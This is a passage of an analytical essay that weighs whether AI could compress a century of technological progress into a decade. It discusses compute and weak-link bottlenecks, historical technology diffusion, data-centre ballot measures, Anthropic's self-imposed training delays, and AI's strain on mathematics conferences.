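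Until that happens, tasks that only people can do may limit the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI becoming cheaper to run and becoming able to do more. In its model, research tasks depend on one another, so even unlimited computing power produces a limited amount of research while some tasks need people. Cheaper copies of an AI that can't choose good research questions would therefore help less and less, but the limit would disappear if the AI learned to choose them.

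### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, most might spend their time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models.

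In the baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the largest systems, the two can hardly replace each other. If a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the computing power of the largest training run, and those runs grow tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much computing power, and a company with a fixed number of research chips can run only a tenth as many.

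The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large systems. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better. But some methods help only at large scale, so experiments on small models could miss them. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on what companies spend on research chips and wages, so their results can't settle the disagreement. AI companies could help settle it by publishing how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI to do research.

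More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest systems more powerful for the same number of chips. Researchers may then need bigger experiments to improve those systems, so efficiency doesn't automatically remove the computing bottleneck. A lack of data could also slow progress in subjects where AI can't check its own answers. A training run can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving a finished model without starting again.

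In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) conclude that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. That seems a fair reading. The case for a century of progress in a decade depends less on this dispute than the case for a sudden leap in AI does, because the conservative scenario includes no feedback loop. That scenario still needs chip supply to keep growing, software to keep improving, or both.

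### Weak links

Researchers in most fields need laboratories, instruments and time as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 P^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P doesn't grow, the sudden-jump method requires about 7,400 times as much thinking, instead of 620 times. The argument allows for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the conservative case.

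This formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, so that a laboratory with one microscope could match one with a thousand if its scientists thought hard enough. Many economists reject that assumption. They argue that progress depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole process when they are scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

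The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. It equals 1 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. In weak-link models it is below 1, and then even infinite amounts of one input have a limited effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, total output rises by a factor of

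(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3 and by half with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

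A century of ordinary progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, matching that would require infinitely productive machines to take over about 95 percent of the economy if σ were 0.3, 71 percent if it were 0.5, and 34 percent if it were 0.75. At 0.75, automating remote work alone would nearly be enough. The formula assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI don't move into the remaining tasks. If they did, output would rise further.

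The same reasoning applies within research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's 70 percent share for thinking and their λ of 3/4, but assumes unlimited thinking from the first day of the decade and varies σ.

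| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research effort | Years of progress in a decade, with no new equipment | Years of progress in a decade, with 16 times the equipment by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 12 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 19 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 37 times | 57 | 94 |
| 1 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Much of the disagreement over whether AI could bring a century of progress in a decade is about the value of σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments and other physical work. If σ is 1, the conservative case provides far more thinking than is needed. If σ is 0.5, no amount of thinking is enough, and even a rapid expansion of laboratories and factories would bring only about 40 years of progress in ten. Nobody has measured σ well for research as a whole, and it probably differs between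 fields. It may also rise over time if researchers find new ways to replace experiments with computation.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole economy, with σ at 0.3. If AI continues past patterns of automation, American growth rises only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, which is still only about five times the usual 2 percent. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

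These simulations depend on a doubtful measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines had taken over at different dates. From its answers, they calculate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. This figure determines how quickly growth accelerates in their slower simulation. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates imply, the minimum drops to 0.1 points.

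Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this approach but expects automation to arrive earlier. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent in 2040, compared with the 13 percent it gives as Jones and Tonetti's fastest rate for that year. The 13 percent figure is somewhat higher than the one in their March version. The weak-links argument can't resolve a disagreement about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes once machines can do everything.

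### Simulations, better experiments and robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical limits will slow technological progress, but not enough to prevent a century's worth in a decade. They argue that fast-moving fields could make up for slow ones, which works if progress means new knowledge but much less well if it means productivity, as it does in their equation. An industry that becomes extremely productive, as farming did, often shrinks as a share of the economy because its products become so cheap. They acknowledge this difficulty in a note.

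They also expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and parts of biology, and they expect AI to find new results in existing data. Simulation would raise σ because it turns a physical task into a computing task. But scientists can trust a simulation only where they understand the system well or have enough measurements to check it. Proteins meet this standard better than patients do, as Levitt pointed out about drug trials.

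Where experiments remain necessary, AI could choose them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. The gain could be large in fields where most experiments fail or reveal little. If a laboratory now runs ten experiments for each useful result, choosing perfectly could make it ten times more productive. Any further gain would require making each experiment more informative, and better choices would not shorten an experiment that has to follow cells or patients for a year.

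Robots could increase the supply of equipment and physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot costing $100,000 could work about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It would bring in $250,000 a year and cost perhaps $25,000 to run, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes the robot can do the employee's whole job, which they acknowledge today's robots can't. They expect AI to solve the problem of controlling robots, and mass production to lower their cost.

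Factories would still take time to build. New power stations and advanced factories take about one to three years, not counting permits. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory can build another like it in two years, and three quarters of the factories are building new ones at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in a decade. The last column of the table above uses this growth in equipment. At a σ of 0.5, it roughly doubles the years of progress, but the total is still well short of a hundred.

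The robots would also have to exist at the start of the decade. If AI took five years to design good ones and get them into production, only the remaining five years would benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that faster technological progress could lag a few years behind increased research effort, but argue that this would only delay the fast decade. They are probably right if robots can eventually do nearly all physical work. Until then, the argument is much stronger for subjects where researchers work mainly on computers than for technology as a whole.

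## Which historical lessons carry over to AI

How much AI could speed up technological change overall depends on what else delays each technology. The table divides the historical cases, and generative AI so far, into the four intervals and gives the most likely reason for the pace of each.

| Technology | Invention wait | Development time | Diffusion | Payoff delay | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
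| Printing in Europe | a few decades at most | unclear | 50 years to reach 60 of the 100 largest cities | up to a century for city growth | trade secrets, then readers and official permission |
| Steam in Britain | unclear | none for mines, 130 years for an economical high-pressure mill engine | level with water power by 1830, after 118 years | another 20 to 40 years | knowledge of how to build better engines |
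| Electricity in American factories | unclear | under 20 years to reach one motor per machine | about 31 years from 10 to 90 percent | disputed, perhaps very short | the price and supply of power, then old factories |
| Smallpox vaccine | possibly centuries | 2 years | 4 years to major European cities, about 180 to the whole world | two weeks per person | fragile vaccine, staff and money |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 2 days after the genome | 11 months, after 30 years of mRNA research | a year in rich countries, unfinished after two in poor ones | weeks | trials, then supply |
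| Atomic bomb | little or none | 6 years 7 months | nine states in 81 years | none | plants to make the material, then politics |
| Nuclear power | 4 years at most | 12 to 14 years | 42 years to its peak share, then decline | none | construction costs |
| Computers in the United States | unclear | under 10 years | about 40 years to reach half of workers | a few years | price, then reorganisation of firms |
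| Generative AI | unclear | 2 years | 3.5 years to reach 45 percent of American workers, but only 6 percent of working hours | not yet over | learning and reorganisation |

AI might most shorten the wait before an invention, but many of the table's entries for that wait are unclear or guesses. The delays that historians can date mostly came later, in factories, trials and construction. Those dates may therefore understate AI's likely effect, because they leave out the years it could have saved before an invention.

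### Payoffs wait for complementary changes

Printing, electricity and computers were slow to bring benefits, at least partly because readers, factories and firms had to change first. Hybrid corn and vaccines required little other change and brought benefits almost immediately. The delay therefore depends on how well a technology fits the way people already live and work, so even a very important technology may bring benefits quickly.

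Generative AI suits some kinds of work much better than others. Most firms in international surveys report no effect on productivity yet, but the designers of the HAWK signature scheme could act on Claude's attack within a day, without reorganising anything.

The clearest early payoff is in the AI industry itself. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that share into a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Even a speed-up near the bottom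 of that range would be a quick payoff compared with most of the technologies in the table. Unlike a hospital, an AI company can reorganise its own research without asking a regulator or a customer.

This lesson also depends on the same organisations continuing to do the work. A translation agency that gives its translators AI has to retrain them and change how it checks and prices their work, but a customer who sends documents to an AI system instead of the agency has much less to change. Electricity offered fewer shortcuts of this kind because a new competitor still had to build a factory. Where AI can provide a whole service, the benefits may come from customers switching to it rather than from existing firms reorganising. They will probably take longer to arrive where the law or public trust ties a service to existing organisations, as in medicine.

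### Installed equipment slows replacement

Water wheels delayed steam in American mills by about a decade, and some factories kept their drive shafts long after electricity had become cheap. The delay is much shorter when a new technology can use existing equipment, as 4G used mobile masts and AI uses phones and computers.

Old equipment can also survive because the new technology isn't good enough yet. In a Roots of Progress (2024) essay, Jason Crawford notes that farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine. Steam engines were too heavy for most fields, so tractors became common only after the internal combustion engine offered more power for its weight. If people still do a job without AI because today's AI does it badly, slow adoption now is poor evidence of how fast a better system would spread.

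Railways at first increased the number of horses, because passengers and goods still had to travel between the station and their destination. An 1860 American census report noted the increase. Before AI replaces any of the people who check its results, it may likewise create more work for them.

Unlike mill owners, users of AI have few old machines to scrap, but AI companies need new data centres and the power to run them.

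### Thinking can't shorten a physical test

This lesson carries over best to medicine. The trial of the AI-designed drug rentosertib will treat each patient for 52 weeks, as it would if a chemist had designed the molecule. The lesson doesn't apply to mathematics or much of software, where computers can test results quickly.

In most other fields, researchers can't shorten a given test, but they can try to need fewer tests or run several at once. Suppose each drug candidate has a chance q of succeeding, and companies test k candidates in each round of trials. The average number of rounds before a success is

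1 / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

| Chance that a candidate succeeds | One at a time | Eight at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 percent, roughly the present rate | 8.3 rounds | 1.6 rounds |
| 24 percent | 4.2 rounds | 1.1 rounds |

Doubling the success rate halves the wait if companies test one drug candidate at a time. Testing eight at once saves more time, but it costs more and needs more patients. The formula also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently, and eight versions of the same idea would often fail together. However good the candidates are, the wait can't fall below one round of testing, which takes at least three years for most drugs.

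Developers can also save time between tests, as Moderna did by overlapping its COVID-19 vaccine trials. How long testing has taken is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could be done, and the difference depends partly on money and regulation.

### Concentrated effort shortens development

The Manhattan Project and the COVID-19 vaccines both succeeded quickly, partly because scientists already understood most of the basic science and governments paid for several approaches before they knew which would work. OpenAI had similar advantages on a smaller scale when it worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, since it already had a related result and millions of dollars to spend.

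Large budgets helped less with nuclear power stations, whose designs and rules often changed during construction. They may also help little with the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem until someone does the preliminary work.

AI makes it much cheaper to apply a lot of thinking to one problem, but it has not made construction much cheaper. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on building plants, so the bomb would have been almost as expensive even if the research had been free. For a problem that requires only thinking, a university or a rich individual could now pay several million dollars for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, which would once have occupied hundreds of mathematicians for a year.

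The famous successes probably make crash programmes look more reliable than they are. A project that spent heavily on four methods and found that none worked would be much less likely to appear in a history of technology.

### The public can halt a technology's spread

Public opposition helped close every nuclear power station in Italy and Germany. In Britain, resistance to compulsory smallpox vaccination won parents the right to refuse it, but vaccination continued. Opposition to AI has so far concentrated on data centres.

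On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens, rather than elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures. Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group that tracks the opposition.

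Ohio had the most measures. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that all 18 communities that voted there chose restrictions. Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

Local restrictions on data centres will probably have little immediate effect on AI. Many apply only to sites above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law also often protects projects that already have approval. Some measures go further, such as a ten-year Kansas ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had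 delayed only three projects. These totalled 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to come into service by 2027.

A town that bans a data centre can also keep using AI, because the chips can be in another state. Many of its voters may not object to using AI. Campaigners told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up their utility bills, and a leading opponent in Ohio told WOWO that she was not against AI in general. Local votes alone are therefore unlikely to stop people from using AI, though they could make it more expensive.

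State or national limits would matter more. Campaigners in Ohio want a vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. A company would need 40 sites of that size to replace a one-gigawatt development. Companies can still use small sites to answer users' questions, but a very large training run works best with its chips close together.

Limits on construction could also slow research. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, the supply of AI chips doubles every year. If opposition cut that growth to 50 percent a year, the supply would grow only 58-fold in a decade. Leaving aside better software, their growth equation then gives about 37 years of progress in the decade instead of about 80. The public could greatly reduce AI's effect on research without banning AI, as long as the limits applied widely enough that companies couldn't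 build elsewhere.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also slow AI themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

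In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so its researchers can make up most of the lost time. The Manhattan Project gained speed by running several steps at once, and a project organised that way loses little time when only one step stops.

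Anthropic is also trying a rule that makes it wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
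|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 days in the first two columns) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These waits have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they apply to every new model. Researchers would always be working with a slightly older assistant, and the lost progress would add up. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not add the year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risks. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days, so a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

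All of these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, much sooner than many others do. If new capabilities depend more on large training runs than the model assumes, Anthropic's delay could set it back by closer to the full six weeks.

No leading company slowed the spread of any of the six historical technologies by holding itself back. Nuclear weapons stayed rare partly because governments made agreements and inspected one another's plants. Lifland thinks AI needs something similar, because making the risks very small would take years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

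### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925, to show what a century of change in a decade might be like. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a single year.

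The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted 13 days. If the century beginning in 1925 had been compressed into a decade, the crisis would have begun in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

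MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a world in which technology speeds up tenfold but people don't. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of normal waking time. Election cycles and school years would stay the same length, so a president would face 40 years of technological change in one four-year term, as much as occurred between 1925 and 1965.

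The missile crisis is a less convincing example because its 13-day length depended on how long ships took to sail and governments took to negotiate. Faster invention would not necessarily have shortened either. If technology advanced faster but nothing else sped up, most crises might last about as long as before, but leaders would face them more often and with less experience of the weapons involved. Some new weapons would also give leaders less time to react, as missiles did compared with bombers.

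MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help leaders considerably in understanding events and comparing options, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. For example, members of a parliament can read a summary of a bill in a minute, but they still have to agree on it.

### Strain on mathematics in 2026

A small version of this problem has already appeared in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading annual conference on the theory of computing, had 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 submissions for each of the two previous editions.

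*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference committee's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions and make all submissions public, with the authors' names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The committee changed its rules within one annual cycle, which is quick for an institution. But the rules mostly ration reviewers' attention rather than add to it. If submissions doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get half as much of their time unless AI did some of the reviewing. AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the people who can judge whether a proof matters have more to do, much as horses had more work after railways arrived.

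Universities face a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

Careers are harder to adjust than conference rules. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in September 2022 chose mathematics before ChatGPT existed and won't finish until 2027. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds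 of AI-generated results, so the figure might have been higher a few weeks later. But worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test of whether AI is following the historical pattern. AI probably resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, and probably doesn't if it overwhelms them within months. The evidence from mathematics is mixed so far, as a conference adapted within months but young researchers lost confidence in their careers just as quickly. Mathematics may also be unusual, since few other subjects have results that a computer can check so easily.

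### How much can six technologies prove?

None of the six historical technologies brought a century of progress in a decade, but six cases are too few to rule out an exception. If they were a random sample of very important technologies, and a share x of all such technologies brought progress that fast, the chance of finding none in six would be (1 − x)⁶. That chance stays above 5 percent until x reaches about 39 percent, so even a fairly common outcome could be missing from the sample.

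The six are not a random sample either. Five of them are famous because they spread almost everywhere, and people often choose whichever one suits their argument. The six are also not independent, since computers needed electricity and nuclear power stations use steam.

The choice of starting date is even more open, and it can make AI's progress look either extraordinarily fast or rather slow. Generative AI is four years old if it began with ChatGPT, but artificial intelligence is 70 if dated from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field. That is much older than electric power was when American factories finally surged.

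People did the inventing in every historical case. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that AI would start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that most claims about what it can't do would then become irrelevant. The historical cases can't test that prediction, but they are more useful for judging what happens after an invention, because hospitals, voters and construction crews will still be involved even if AI does the research.

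Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularities, meaning breaks so sharp that existing laws and institutions stop working. Printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons caused upheaval, but societies eventually developed ways to govern them. This is reassuring only if societies have enough time to do the same with AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear test, whereas AI could bring a century of technological change within a decade.

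Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so Crawford guesses that the transition to AI might take decades. Calling this a guess is sensible, because the trend is based on only two earlier transitions. Change could still be fast during those decades, since Crawford thinks sustained economic growth of more than 10 percent a year is possible once the transition is under way.

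Some of the improvements that Crawford expected to take time have already arrived. In the 2024 essay, Crawford described AI as having little memory and little ability to plan. Two years later, AI agents could often finish day-long software tasks. This suggests that technical improvements can come quickly, but the forecast of decades could still be right, because Crawford also expected whole systems to need redesigning around AI.

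In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute is less about AI than about how people think history works. Those who expect AI to transform society tend to extend exponential curves into the future, while many sceptics expect growth to level off in an S-curve. Both methods have produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

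Fisher and Severini are right that past data can't show which curve AI will follow, but they go too far in treating the main questions as ones evidence can't answer. For example, they cite the concern that AI trained on human work may be able only to repeat what people already do, which would prevent it from improving itself. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that concern.

They also warn that predicting powerful AI can make it more likely to arrive, because companies and governments that believe it is inevitable have a reason to build it before their rivals do. Amodei's position partly fits this description. He wants the industry to slow down, but WPXI quotes him rejecting a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".
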